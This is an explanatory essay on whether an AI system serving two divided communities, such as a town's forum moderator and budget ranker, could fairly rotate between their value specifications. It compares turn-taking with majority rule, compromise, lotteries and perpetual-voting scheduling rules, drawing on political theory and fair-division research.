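# Taking turns as a way to settle value conflict in AI systems that serve divided groups

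## What would it mean for an AI system to take turns between groups' values?

AI alignment is usually defined as the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, but that definition doesn't specify whose. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. This matters most when one system serves people who disagree. One approach is for the system to follow each group's values in turn, as rival parties and communities in some countries have taken turns holding the top political office.

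For example, a town might have two communities, one with 60% of the residents and the other with 40%, that share an AI system. The system moderates the town's public forum and ranks residents' requests for public money. The council funds requests in that order until the money runs out. The larger community wants the system to remove posts that insult anyone's religion, and it would spend first on old buildings and places of worship. The smaller community wants nearly all posts left up and would spend first on housing and buses. Neither side is making a mistake that better information would correct. The town's system is a shared deployment, meaning one AI system whose decisions bind or serve several groups at once.

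### Putting a group's values into a system

A value specification is the written rules, examples or reward model that specify what a group wants the system to favour. The simplest kind is a page of instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a moderation model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, and produces a classification and its reasoning. Whoever runs the forum writes the policy. Because the model takes the policy as input for each decision, a new policy takes effect without retraining. The town would need two policy files, one from each community, and its operator would swap them when a turn ended.

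Real forums already work in roughly this way. *Experiments with AI based moderation on Discourse Meta* describes how a developer working on the official forum of Discourse, a forum-software project, launched an AI moderator on a quiet day and then rewrote its prompt so that it would raise more alarms. A few lines of new text changed the moderator's purpose, telling it, among other things, to view the forum as a shared resource, like a public park.

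The town could instead instil each community's values through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. Here the examples would be posts that the community's members had marked "keep" or "remove". Older moderation classifiers learn in a similar way. OpenAI explains that these classifiers are not given the written policy and must infer it from thousands of labelled posts, so changing the policy requires retraining. The town would therefore keep two trained models and switch between them. That costs more but may be more accurate, since OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model. Written rules can also be used in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behaviour, and the company uses it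 to train the model.

A reward model scores an AI system's possible outputs by how well they suit a person or group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a separate reward model for each stakeholder. The main system drafts a varied set of candidate decisions, each reward model on a "jury" ranks all of them, and a voting rule picks the winner. A rotation could keep this design without the vote, so that only one community's reward model would rank the candidates during a given turn.

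Whichever route the town takes, the content has to come from the communities themselves. It would probably work badly to just tell the system to moderate "as a member of the smaller community would". Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a demographic phrase in a prompt may trigger an exaggerated association, and that a change in a model's behaviour is no evidence that it now matches what the group wants.

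The developer of the underlying model also keeps some decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules for its models into hard rules, which neither customers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. The defaults cover tone, format and point of view. The two communities would take turns only over the decisions the developer left open, which for a forum and a small budget are probably most of what they care about.

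### Temporal pluralism and the alternatives

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) propose a new form of alignment with several stakeholders called temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. They observe that when preferences conflict, a single decision may suit only some of the people it affects, but later decisions can make up for it. For example, an AI assistant might book restaurants for five friends who often eat together and like different food. It cannot please all five with one dinner, but it can over a series of dinners. They distinguish this from cases where people's preferences change over time or where people have preferences about order, such as dessert after the main course.

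A turn is a period, or a set of decisions, in which the system follows one group's value specification, and a handover is the moment when one group's turn ends and the next group's begins. Temporal pluralism is broader than turn-taking, because a system could achieve it without turns, for instance by tracking which groups have done badly lately and favoring them. Klassen and colleagues devote much of their paper to a formula for scoring histories of how groups have fared. They mention turn-taking only twice, once as a possible answer where some periods matter more than others and once as a human practice worth studying. Having a turn also doesn't guarantee that a group benefits from it. The smaller community might control the forum for a month in which nobody posts anything contentious.

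The town has other options:

- Under majority choice, the system follows the larger community's specification in every decision.
- Averaging blends the two specifications into one target, which is close to what Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, say standard training on human feedback does when it fits a model to the "average" preference.
- A lottery draws at random whose specification will govern each decision, with odds of 60 to 40.
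- A system that shows all views sets out each community's position and picks none, and Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) would judge its answers by whether equal and high shares of each side call them fair to their perspective.
- Each community could run a separate system, as platforms often do when they train one model per moderation policy, a practice that *CoPE* (2025) reports from earlier research.

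The last two options, showing both views and running separate systems, do not work for much of what the town's system does. A post must either stay up or come down, so showing both views does not settle whether to remove it. Separate systems could handle the forum if the town were willing to have two forums, but the budget is harder. The council could split it 60 to 40 and let each community rank requests for its own share, which would work for small grants but not for anything the town can build only once, such as a bridge. When a decision binds everyone and cannot be divided, the remaining options are majority choice, averaging, a lottery or turns.

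A lottery is the method most similar to turn-taking. Sorensen and colleagues use the term distributional pluralism for a model that gives each answer as often as a reference population would. Klassen and colleagues note that this is nearly the same as the simplest rule for temporal pluralism, which satisfies each stakeholder a fair fraction of the time. Over many decisions, a 60–40 lottery and a 60–40 rotation would give the smaller community the same share. The rotation fixes in advance which decisions go to that community, while the lottery leaves it with about an 8% chance of losing all five draws in any given run of five.

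### Turns by calendar, by decision and by subject

A calendar rotation switches specifications on fixed dates. In a ten-month cycle, the larger community's specification would be in force for six months and the smaller community's for four. Residents could look up whose rules applied on any day, which is a considerable advantage in a forum. But they could also hold back a rude post or a funding request until the rules favored it. And if the year's one bitter dispute broke out in March, its outcome would depend on whose specification was in force that month.

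The operator could assign turns by number of decisions instead of by days. Of every five budget rounds, the system would rank requests by the larger community's specification in three and by the smaller community's in two. This seems to suit the budget, where rounds are few and of similar size. It would work badly for the forum, because if the specification changed from post to post, two nearly identical insults written a minute apart could be treated differently, and members wouldn't know which rule to follow when writing.

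Communities can also take turns by subject area, with each community's specification governing different subjects. The larger community's specification might govern the forum while the smaller community's governs the ranking of requests. Unless the communities swap subjects at intervals, neither hands anything over, so this is as much a division as a rotation. O'Leary's encyclopedia entry *Democracy, Consociational* describes a similar political arrangement, in which groups govern themselves in agreed domains, such as schools that teach in different languages. The parallel is imperfect because a community that runs its own schools governs its own members, whereas a community whose specification governed the town's forum would permanently govern the other community as well on that subject.

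The town could also mix these, with a calendar for the forum and a count of rounds for the budget.

No deployed AI system appears to do any of this. A brief search of the web and research preprints found none, though it did not cover news archives, and there is little sign of one in the research literature. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and sorted the field's aims into three: covering the range of views people hold, following a stated perspective faithfully, and matching the shares of opinion in a population. Taking turns is not among them, and their references do not include the 2024 proposal of temporal pluralism. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites the proposal, but for the separate problem of stakeholders whose values shift. The proposal is a position paper that Klassen and colleagues presented as a poster at a workshop of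 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and it describes no deployment.

If a model reads its policy at run time, a scheduled job that replaces one policy file with another would be enough to start a rotation, so missing technology does not explain the absence of such rotations. Replacing the file would not show that the system then behaved as each community intended.

### Why compare it with political office

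There is no record of AI systems taking turns between groups' values, so the nearest evidence comes from politics. A presidency resembles the town's indivisible decisions because one person holds it at a time and everyone lives under the result, including those who voted the other way. The groups that compete for it usually have to keep living together afterwards. Some divided countries have rotated the presidency between groups for years, and their failures and successes are equally useful as evidence.

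Power-sharing is any arrangement that stops one group from holding all political power. Consociation is a specific form of it that combines joint government, proportional shares of posts, group autonomy and mutual vetoes. The political scientist Arend Lijphart revived the term, which the jurist Johannes Althusius had used in 1603. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) found the same four-part pattern in settlements as far apart as the Netherlands in 1917, Lebanon in 1943, Colombia in 1958 and South Africa in 1994. Except in South Africa, leaders reached these settlements without copying an earlier case, which Lijphart takes as a sign that the logic of sharing power is compelling. They made most of the settlements amid great tension or violence, so much of the record comes from countries with far more at stake than a forum and a budget.

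Lijphart used "power-sharing" as a synonym for consociation. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart (2019), in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, later cautioned against treating the two as the same, because power-sharing is much broader. Rotation shows why the distinction matters, since it is a form of power-sharing but not one of the four consociational principles. Rival groups govern at the same time in a consociation and one after another under rotation, though a country can combine the two.

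A rotation of value specifications also has to name its groups before the first turn, as some consociations do. Bogaards and colleagues distinguish settlements that name the groups in advance, for example through quotas, from settlements that let elections decide which groups will share power. Under rotation, a resident of the town who belongs to neither community, or to both, has no turn. Scholars of consociation call people in this position "others", and a growing body of work studies how they fare.

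The comparison is weakest on who or what holds the office. A president has a career, allies and often a wish to stay. A value specification is a text, so it has no motive to prolong its turn, but it also can't bargain with the other side or relax a rule that is about to cause a riot. This inability matters a good deal because Bogaards and colleagues regard effective leadership by the heads of the rival groups as indispensable to a working consociation.

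LaCroix draws a related contrast between human agents, who bring their own values to a job, and AI systems, which have only the objectives that people program into them. This contrast is too simple for current models. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its published rules, in part because training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with them. A model may therefore have leanings that neither community wrote into its specification. Ambition also remains in the town, among the people who draft each specification and perhaps in the operator who decides when to install the next one.

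## When is taking turns fairer than majority rule, compromise or a lottery?

Majority choice is the obvious default for the town's AI system, because it counts every resident once and disappoints fewer of them on each decision than siding with the smaller community would. Lani Guinier, an American law professor, argued that this is not enough to make it fair. She had represented Black voters for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. President Clinton nominated her in 1993 to lead the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, then withdrew the nomination after conservatives attacked her writings on voting.

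### Why a permanent majority is different

Guinier's *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power* sets out three assumptions that make winner-takes-all voting look fair. The main one, reciprocity, is that today's majority has a selfish reason to treat the minority well because it could lose members to the minority and then lose the next vote. The others are that people who lose in one district have like-minded representatives elsewhere, and that a district's residents share enough interests for one person to serve them all. A permanent majority undermines all three. The town has one system and no other districts, so its smaller community would depend almost entirely on reciprocity.

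*The Tyranny Of The Majority*, a talk by Guinier, describes elections in Phillips County, Arkansas, where Black residents made up 53% of the population but only 44% of the electorate. Candidates for county-wide office needed a majority, and if nobody got one, the top two went to a run-off two weeks later. White voters could split their votes among several white candidates in the first round, then unite behind whichever one reached the run-off. No Black candidate had won a county-wide election that century. Sam Whitfield, a Black candidate, testified that he had led a first round with about 44% of the vote. The white candidate who came third told him that he was the best qualified, but that a white farmer could not support him publicly and remain in the county.

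Guinier's side sued and lost. By her account, the judge agreed that they had proved the facts the law required, but ruled against them, reasoning that a challenge to a majority requirement was a challenge to democracy. She found it hard to call a rule democratic when it gave 56% of the electorate all the power, year after year.

A review of Guinier's book in Boston Review uses an example to show how polarised voting removes the motive to be fair. Suppose a district has 80 white voters, of whom 45 are Democrats and 35 Republicans, and 20 Black voters. The Democrats need six Black votes to win and the Republicans need sixteen, so both parties should want to offer Black voters something. But the Democrats won't make an offer that gains them six Black votes if it also loses them ten white ones.

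Guinier got her alternative from her four-year-old son. A children's magazine showed six children choosing a game, four voting for tag and two for hide and seek, and asked which game they would play. He answered that they would play both, tag first. Guinier called this a taking-turns solution, and in *The Case for Cumulative Voting* she wanted taking turns to be central to how people think about representation.

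Her practical proposal was cumulative voting rather than rotation. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give them all to one candidate. If the town elected a council of five this way, a group could guarantee itself one seat with just over a sixth of the voters and two seats with just over a third. The smaller community would win two seats but could then lose every divided vote by three to two. Cass Sunstein, reviewing the book for The New Republic, also doubted that a lone minority representative would be much progress. Literal turns avoid this problem because they give the smaller community control of some decisions.

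Taking turns gives groups less reason to form alliances than cumulative voting does. The groups in a rotation are set in advance, and none needs another's support to get its next turn. Under cumulative voting, voters regroup at each election and have a reason to form alliances across racial lines, which is partly why Guinier liked it.

### Who has a claim to turns

Guinier's argument is weakest on who counts as a permanent loser, and Sunstein concentrated on that question. Everyone belongs to many groups, and most groups never elect one of their own. Groups such as Volvo drivers and optometrists still do well enough if candidates compete for their votes. The majority also contains many minorities that disagree with one another, so a group that usually loses may still win concessions. Sunstein thought there might be a stronger case where prejudice shuts a group out of coalitions, where its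 interests directly oppose the majority's, or where people vote in racial blocs. Guinier's claims were narrower than her critics supposed. She said she was not offering a panacea, and Boston Review notes that she reserved cumulative voting for extreme cases of local racial discrimination.

These conditions fit what political theorists call a persistent minority, a group that loses nearly every vote because the same majority forms on nearly every issue. The town could check its records for one. If residents split into the same two groups over forum posts, old buildings and buses, the smaller community has a strong claim to taking turns. Its claim is much weaker if many residents of the larger community also want more buses, because it will then win some disputes by majority vote.

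Giving everyone an equal vote does not stop a minority from losing every time. Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that strict majority rule serves equality only under formal conditions that ignore the power people gain from belonging to a larger group. If all the town's residents voted by tossing a coin, each would have the same chance of casting the deciding vote. When they vote as two blocs, the larger community always wins. Abizadeh concludes that political equality sometimes requires institutions that depart from majority rule. His main example is federalism, but his reasoning seems to extend to taking turns.

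The political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied a Vermont town of 350 adults and a crisis centre that its 41 employees ran as equals. In the early 1980s, she distinguished unitary democracy, in which people with a common interest reason together until they agree, from adversary democracy, in which interests conflict and people vote. She argued that equal power matters mainly as a way to protect everyone's interests equally, and that majority voting fails to do this when the same minority always loses. She lists taking turns as one way to handle a real conflict, along with bargaining and distributing benefits in proportion. She also found that groups used to consensus have trouble admitting that a conflict exists, and tend to either keep the status quo or quietly pressure the minority to go along.

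So the town should take turns only on subjects where the communities' interests diverge. Both presumably want the system to remove spam and reject fraudulent funding requests, so taking turns on those tasks would achieve nothing. Mansbridge's work also suggests a drawback. She thought people find it hard to be "selfish now and selfless ten minutes later", so a town that gets used to dividing control may become worse at noticing what its communities have in common.

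### Compromise against turns, in numbers

Even a persistent minority might do better under a permanent compromise than by taking turns. Suppose the forum's policy can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The larger community's ideal is 0, where the system removes every post that insults a religion, and the smaller community's ideal is 1, where all such posts stay up. If they take equal turns, each community loses nothing during its own turn and 1 during the other's, so each loses 0.5 on average.

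A compromise at the midpoint is 0.5 away from both ideals, and what it costs depends on how loss grows with distance:

- If loss is the square of distance, the midpoint costs each community 0.5², or 0.25. Compromise is twice as good as turns.
- If loss is proportional to distance, the midpoint costs each 0.5, and the two methods tie.
- If loss is the square root of distance, the midpoint costs each √0.5, or about 0.71, and turns are better.

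The loss from taking turns is 0.5 for all three curves because the policy is always at one end of the line, where the curves have the same values.

These curves describe disputes in which small concessions matter to different degrees. When a policy is a quarter of the way from a community's ideal to the other community's, its loss is only about 0.06 with squared loss, but 0.5 with the square root, which is half of the worst possible loss. With the square root, no fixed policy does as well for both communities as equal turns, which give each an average loss of 0.5. To keep the larger community's loss to 0.5, a fixed policy must be within 0.25 of that community's ideal, and the smaller community's loss is then about 0.87 or more.

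Money for small grants probably fits the first curve. Each community would fund its most urgent requests first, so it would lose little by giving up the last few, and the council should divide the money. The forum may fit the second curve. If the system removed half of the religious insults, the larger community would still see insults and the smaller one would still complain of censorship. The bridge fits the second curve more clearly, because half a bridge is useless.

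A yes-or-no question, such as whether to remove a single post, has no midpoint, so the shape of the curve doesn't matter. But a long series of yes-or-no decisions can add up to a compromise. For example, the system could remove only the worst insults, a policy somewhere in the middle of the line even though each decision is at one end. So whether the town can compromise depends partly on whether it is settling one case or writing a general rule.

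By the same calculation, averaging would leave both communities worse off than taking turns on subjects where a halfway policy satisfies nobody. The town could identify these subjects by asking residents whether they would prefer the halfway policy all year or their own policy for half of it. Some residents might exaggerate their dislike of compromise if they expected to gain from a rotation.

A coin toss before each decision gives each community the same expected loss as equal turns, 0.5, but as with the 60–40 lottery, an unlucky community can still lose several decisions in a row. For people who complain that they keep losing, a guaranteed share seems fairer than an equal chance. The case for a lottery is stronger when a decision comes only once and can't be shared.

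### Equal or proportional turns

The town's communities are not the same size, so the town must decide whether to split the turns equally or 60 to 40. With the same numbers as before, the average loss per decision is as follows.

| Rule | Larger community | Smaller community | Average resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Turns, 60 to 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Equal turns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
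| Midpoint, squared loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint, square-root loss | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If each lost decision hurts as much as the last, majority choice harms the average resident less than either equal or 60–40 turns, so anyone who cares only about total harm will prefer it wherever compromise works badly. The persistent-minority argument amounts to rejecting that assumption, since losing a tenth dispute in a row may well hurt more than losing the first. If the harm to a community instead grows with the square of the share of decisions it loses, the average harm under majority choice is still 0.40, but it falls to 0.25 under equal turns and 0.24 under 60–40 turns, the lowest any division of turns can reach.

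Dividing turns in proportion to each community's size treats residents as equals. If each community instead had half of the turns, the communities would be treated as equals, but a resident of the smaller one would have one and a half times the influence of a resident of the larger. Guinier's son chose equal turns, one game for each side, and recognised the larger group's numbers only by letting it go first. That seems generous but reasonable with four children against two, though it would be hard to defend with 95 against five.

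Equal turns also reward groups for splitting. If the larger community divided into two recognised groups of 30%, it would hold two turns out of every three. Under proportional turns, a split would not change its total share of turns. But proportional turns work poorly for very small groups, because a community of 3% would control the forum for about eleven days a year. The town would need to set a minimum size for holding a turn, and some residents would belong to groups too small to qualify.

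Proportional turns seem like the better default. Equal turns make the most sense when the communities are joining a shared system by agreement and the smaller one could reasonably stay out, because that option gives it bargaining power beyond its size.

### Like cases and different dates

Under a calendar rotation, the system might remove a post on 30 June and leave up an identical one on 1 July. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument against treating identical cases differently in this way in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a community, evenly divided over abortion, that allows or forbids it depending on whether the woman was born in an odd or even year. He called such laws "checkerboard" statutes.

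*Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) explains that Dworkin thought checkerboard laws would be fair, because they would reflect how opinion was divided. He also thought they could serve justice, because each side would expect fewer injustices under them than under outright defeat. Only a lasting majority that could count on winning nearly every vote would have good reasons of justice to refuse all such bargains. Yet most people reject checkerboard laws. Dworkin inferred that they must care about a further value, which he called integrity, that requires the state to act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone. A state that passes a checkerboard law has to endorse principles to justify half of what it does and reject them to justify the other half. The operator of the town's system would be in the same position whenever it defended both the June and July decisions.

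One reply is that arbitrary lines are often harmless. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, argues that an abortion law that sorts women by birth year is wrong only because no good reason supports it. A voting age also relies on an arbitrary date of birth, but there is a good reason to draw a line somewhere. A handover date seems to pass this test, since the communities need some way to divide control and any agreed date will do. But a defender of the abortion law could say the same about birth years, so the reply is incomplete. A better distinction is that the abortion law permanently denies some women a choice it allows others, whereas a rotation puts every resident under both sets of rules. This difference matters less when somebody can't wait for the next handover.

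Marmor also criticizes integrity itself. In a society where reasonable people hold incompatible moral views, he argues, a fully coherent body of law could express only one of those views and would exclude the rest. Democracies already produce incoherent law over time, because each new government adds its own statutes to those of its opponents, and Marmor sees nothing regrettable in this. The comparison only partly supports rotation, because a new government has usually won an election, while a handover takes place even if nobody has changed their mind. Marmor also thinks that a new majority should leave many of the old one's laws in place, both for stability and out of respect for the people who supported them. A town that followed his advice would let earlier decisions stand at each handover, so the system would judge every post by the rules in force when its author wrote it.

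Westmoreland accepts Dworkin's conclusion but rejects his explanation, because he thinks justice alone is enough to condemn checkerboard laws. The claim that they serve justice assumes that the aim is to minimise the number of injustices, and that aim could also justify convicting an innocent person to prevent several other wrongs. He adds that if justice required an action yesterday, it requires the same action today in similar circumstances, which implies that a right to speak cannot lapse at the end of June.

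Dworkin objected to dividing matters of principle, but he accepted arbitrary divisions on matters of policy, such as zoning, or parking rules that alternate between the two sides of a street. Whether the town funds a bus shelter before a church roof is plainly a matter of policy, so his objection doesn't apply to taking turns over the budget. Moderation is different, because the smaller community is likely to see leaving posts up as a matter of free speech, and the larger may see removing insults as a matter of equal respect. Strong feelings about such principles also make a halfway policy unsatisfying, so moderation is both where turns do best against compromise and where Dworkin's objection to them is strongest.

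### Irreversible decisions

The calculation assumes that a later turn can make up for an earlier one. Suppose the smaller community uses its first turn to fund replacing an old building with housing. The larger community can't bring the building back when its turn comes. If the first of ten turns settles a question for all ten, the community that holds that turn loses nothing on the question and the other loses everything. The outcome then depends on the start date, which is harder to justify than deciding by majority vote.

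The town could limit turns to decisions that the next community can reverse. This would favour whoever prefers things as they are, even though it sounds neutral. The rule would allow keeping an old building for another year but never demolishing it, so the larger community would permanently get its way on old buildings. The smaller community might reasonably ask for something in return.

It would be fairer to take such decisions out of the rotation and settle each one separately, by joint agreement if possible and by lottery if not. The community that lost could then receive extra turns on other subjects. But the two sides would have to agree roughly how many forum months a building is worth, and they may not. People who worshipped in a building for forty years may also feel that no number of turns makes up for losing it.

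### When the other side's turn is a grave wrong

In these numbers, the other side's turn counts as a loss that one's own turn can balance. Some people would reject that description. A resident who believes public blasphemy is a serious wrong doesn't think a month without it makes up for a month with it, just as a month without theft wouldn't make up for a month in which theft was allowed.

Whether such a resident should accept turns depends on what she thinks she is morally required to do. If she wants as few wrongs as possible, she should accept turns whenever the alternative is losing every time. Dworkin compared this to rescuing some of a tyrant's prisoners when it is impossible to rescue them all. The comparison works well for a persistent minority, but it gives a secure majority no reason to share control, because that majority can prevent everything it regards as wrong by voting. If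 the resident instead believes that she must never take part in an arrangement that permits the wrong, she will refuse turns even when refusing leads to more of it, and calculations about average loss won't persuade her.

Marmor gives the majority a different kind of reason to share control. He regards compromise in a divided society as a virtue of democratic procedure, because a party that never needs to compromise can ignore the interests of everyone who opposes it. A member of the larger community could accept this and still believe that the smaller community's policy is wrong, but she would have to think that her neighbours' disagreement is reasonable and that this limits what she may impose on them. People who think the other side's view is unreasonable don't have this reason to share control.

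Another approach is to bar both communities from deciding the gravest matters during their turns, much as constitutions bar majorities from overriding some rights. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, distinguishes protections for individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from devices that protect the interests of a legislative minority, such as the Senate filibuster. It argues that some minority protections are more essential to liberal democracy than others, and that some work against it. A rule against using a turn to expose residents' private data or incite violence against them would be easy to justify on these grounds, and both communities would probably accept it.

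The two sides are less likely to agree on the matters that divide them. Marmor observes that disputes over basic rights are often about what counts as a basic right. His example is same-sex marriage, which supporters described as a constitutional right and opponents as a matter of tradition outside the constitution's scope. He adds that a decision not to intervene is also a judgment about the conflict. If the town barred its system from acting on religious insults during anyone's turn, every insult would stay up, which is the smaller community's policy.

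## How should the system decide whose turn it is?

Two communities can agree on how many turns each should get and still disagree about the order. If the town's larger community took the first six of ten budget rounds and the smaller one took the last four, the shares would be right, but the smaller community would lose six times before it won anything. The operator therefore needs a way to compare orders and a rule that produces a good one.

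### Scoring an order

Klassen and colleagues score a history of decisions with a temporal pluralism scheme, which has three parts:

- The status function, U, takes everything that has happened so far and returns one number for each group, measuring how well that group has done. The simplest version counts the decisions that went the group's way.
- The aggregation function, W, combines these numbers into one score.
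- The filter, B, picks the moments at which the scheme checks the groups' numbers.

Their example of W is Nash welfare, which multiplies the numbers together. This favors even numbers over uneven ones with the same total, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. If the filter picks several moments, the scheme multiplies the numbers from all of them, as though a group in March and the same group in June were separate stakeholders.

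Suppose the town's two communities each get two of four budget rounds. The larger community (L) could take the first two and the smaller community (S) the last two, or they could alternate.

| When the scheme checks | L L S S | L S L S |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term: after round 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Periodic: after rounds 2 and 4 | (2 × 0) × (2 × 2) = 0 | (1 × 1) × (2 × 2) = 4 |
| Any-time: after every round | 0 | 0 |

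The long-term check gives both orders the same score. The periodic check penalises the first order because the smaller community had won nothing by the halfway point. The any-time check gives both orders zero because one community has always won nothing after the first round. In one experiment in *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by adding 1 to every count before multiplying. With that change, the any-time score is 324 for L L S S and 432 for L S L S.

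Alamdari and colleagues use vaccines to show why the timing of checks matters. Two countries each receive 40,000 doses over four months. If one gets all its doses in the first two months, the totals are equal at the end, but people in the other have waited two months longer for protection. Ordinary measures of fairness often miss such differences. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes learning agents that often scored above 0.9 for fairness while alternating worse than agents acting at random.

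Checks can also follow events instead of dates. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of judging fairness after every million doses. The town could check its forum after every ten contentious posts, so that controlling the forum during a quiet month would not count as a benefit. But very frequent checks can mislead. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that delivers goods in rounds and seems to ignore some people until it finishes each round. Checking once per full cycle of turns seems like a reasonable default, provided the cycle is short.

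The score also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. If each community counts as one, Nash welfare is highest when they take equal turns. If each resident counts as one, with, say, three in the larger community and two in the smaller, it is highest when turns are proportional. Over five budget rounds, giving the larger community three turns and the smaller two scores 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108, compared with 72 for two to three and 64 for four to one. So the town has to choose between equal and proportional turns before it can use the formula.

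### Rotations, lotteries and credit

A scheme can rank different orders of turns, but the operator still needs a procedure for picking the next group. To see the differences between procedures more easily, suppose three groups share ten decisions and disagree about all of them. A has 50% of the residents, B has 30% and C has 20%.

The simplest fixed rotation runs in blocks, A A A A A B B B C C, so C waits through eight decisions before its first turn.

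In a lottery with odds of 50, 30 and 20, C has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting no turn in ten rounds. The chance that the groups get exactly five, three and two turns is about 8.5%. Over a thousand decisions, the luck mostly evens out, and C's share would fall between 17.5% and 22.5% about 95% of the time. A lottery therefore suits long series of small decisions much better than ten budget rounds. It also needs no record of past turns, and residents can't save a request for a favourable date if the operator makes the draw after the request arrives.

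Under a credit rule, the operator tracks each group's credit. In every round, the operator adds each group's share to its credit, gives the turn to the group with the most credit, and then subtracts 1 from that group's credit. The table shows the credits just before the subtraction, with ties going to A.

| Decision | A | B | C | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
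| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | C |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | A |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | B |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | A |

The order is A B C A A B A C B A, which gives A five turns, B three and C two. No group is ever more than half a turn ahead of or behind its exact share. In the block rotation, C is 1.6 turns behind after the eighth decision.

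After the tenth decision, all three credits return to zero and the order repeats. So when the groups disagree about everything and every decision counts the same, the credit rule produces a fixed, well-spaced rotation that the operator could publish in advance. The rule becomes more useful when the groups sometimes agree or some decisions matter more than others.

### Perpetual voting and its successors

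The computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting in 2020 as a framework for groups that make many decisions over time. In each round, voters approve one or more options, and a rule picks the winner using the record of past rounds but no information about future ones. One outcome can satisfy several groups, since no group is assigned the turn.

Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, compare seven such rules. One of them, Perpetual Consensus, becomes the credit rule above if each voter always wants the same single option. They show that in that case it matches a method of allocating parliamentary seats based on a proposal by the philosopher Gottlob Frege.

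The system could apply each group's value specification to a forum post to work out which outcomes that group would accept, so residents wouldn't have to vote on every post. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) discusses a similar idea called virtual democracy, in which machine-learning models vote on people's behalf when there are too many votes for them to cast themselves.

Another of Lackner's rules gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of past decisions that satisfied that voter. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) illustrate the rule with eight friends choosing where to eat. Five always want pizza and three always want curry. Pizza wins the first dinner by 5 to 3. Each pizza lover's weight then falls to a half, so curry wins the second by 3 to 2.5. Over every eight dinners, pizza wins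 five and curry three.

For the groups of 50%, 30% and 20%, this rule gives the order A B A C A B A A B C. The totals match the credit rule's, but C is 0.8 of a turn behind after the ninth decision. Lackner and Maly show that if groups never change their minds, the weighting rule always gives each group at least its exact share rounded down, though a large group can get too much. Under the same condition, the credit rule can leave a group short, but never gives one more than its exact share rounded up. A small group that worries about missing its turns might prefer the weighting rule's guarantee, even though the credit rule treats it better in this example.

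The weighting rule has another drawback when the groups' views change. It counts wins without regard to when they happened, so a group that won a long run of decisions years ago can lose for a very long time while the others catch up. Lackner and Maly call a run of losses a dry spell, and prove that no rule based only on the number of wins, or only on the number of losses, can limit its length.

If the next turn always went to whoever had lost most often, three groups that never agreed would each get a third of the turns, whatever their sizes. Lackner and Maly prove more generally that no rule whose weights depend only on losses can be proportional. Kozachinskiy and colleagues find that always satisfying the person who has lost most can leave somebody dissatisfied in about half of all rounds, even when no two people clash more than once. Their gentler rule raises a person's weight by a small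 fixed percentage after each loss. When clashes are rare, it keeps everyone's losses to a shrinking fraction of all decisions.

That guarantee does little to help a persistent minority, because it often clashes with the majority. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that if one person always wants pizza and another always wants curry, one of them must lose at least half the time. In a town whose communities oppose each other on everything, a scheduling rule can space out the losses but can't reduce their total number.

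A fixed rotation can also waste turns on requests that everyone supports. The operator could avoid this by splitting the charge of 1 among all the groups that approve the outcome, in proportion to their size. On a unanimous decision, each group would then lose the credit it had just received, and no group's place in the queue would change.

Newer work on temporal fair division studies how to hand out goods or chores that arrive one at a time while keeping the running total fair after every arrival. In the town, the goods would be the turns. Under one common test, an allocation is fair if neither community would swap its own turns for the other's once the operator had removed one turn from the other's list. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) reports that for two parties, there is always an allocation that passes this test after every arrival.

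There are two problems with relying on this result. First, it assumes that the allocator knows the whole sequence and what each item is worth to each party. *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (2026) contrasts this assumption with settings where the future is unknown. The town may know its next five budget rounds but not its next five forum disputes. Second, stricter tests can be impossible to pass at every step, as Choi and Li (2026) prove in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints*. They also study what becomes possible if the allocator may take back a limited number of earlier items, but a town can't take back a bus shelter it has already built.

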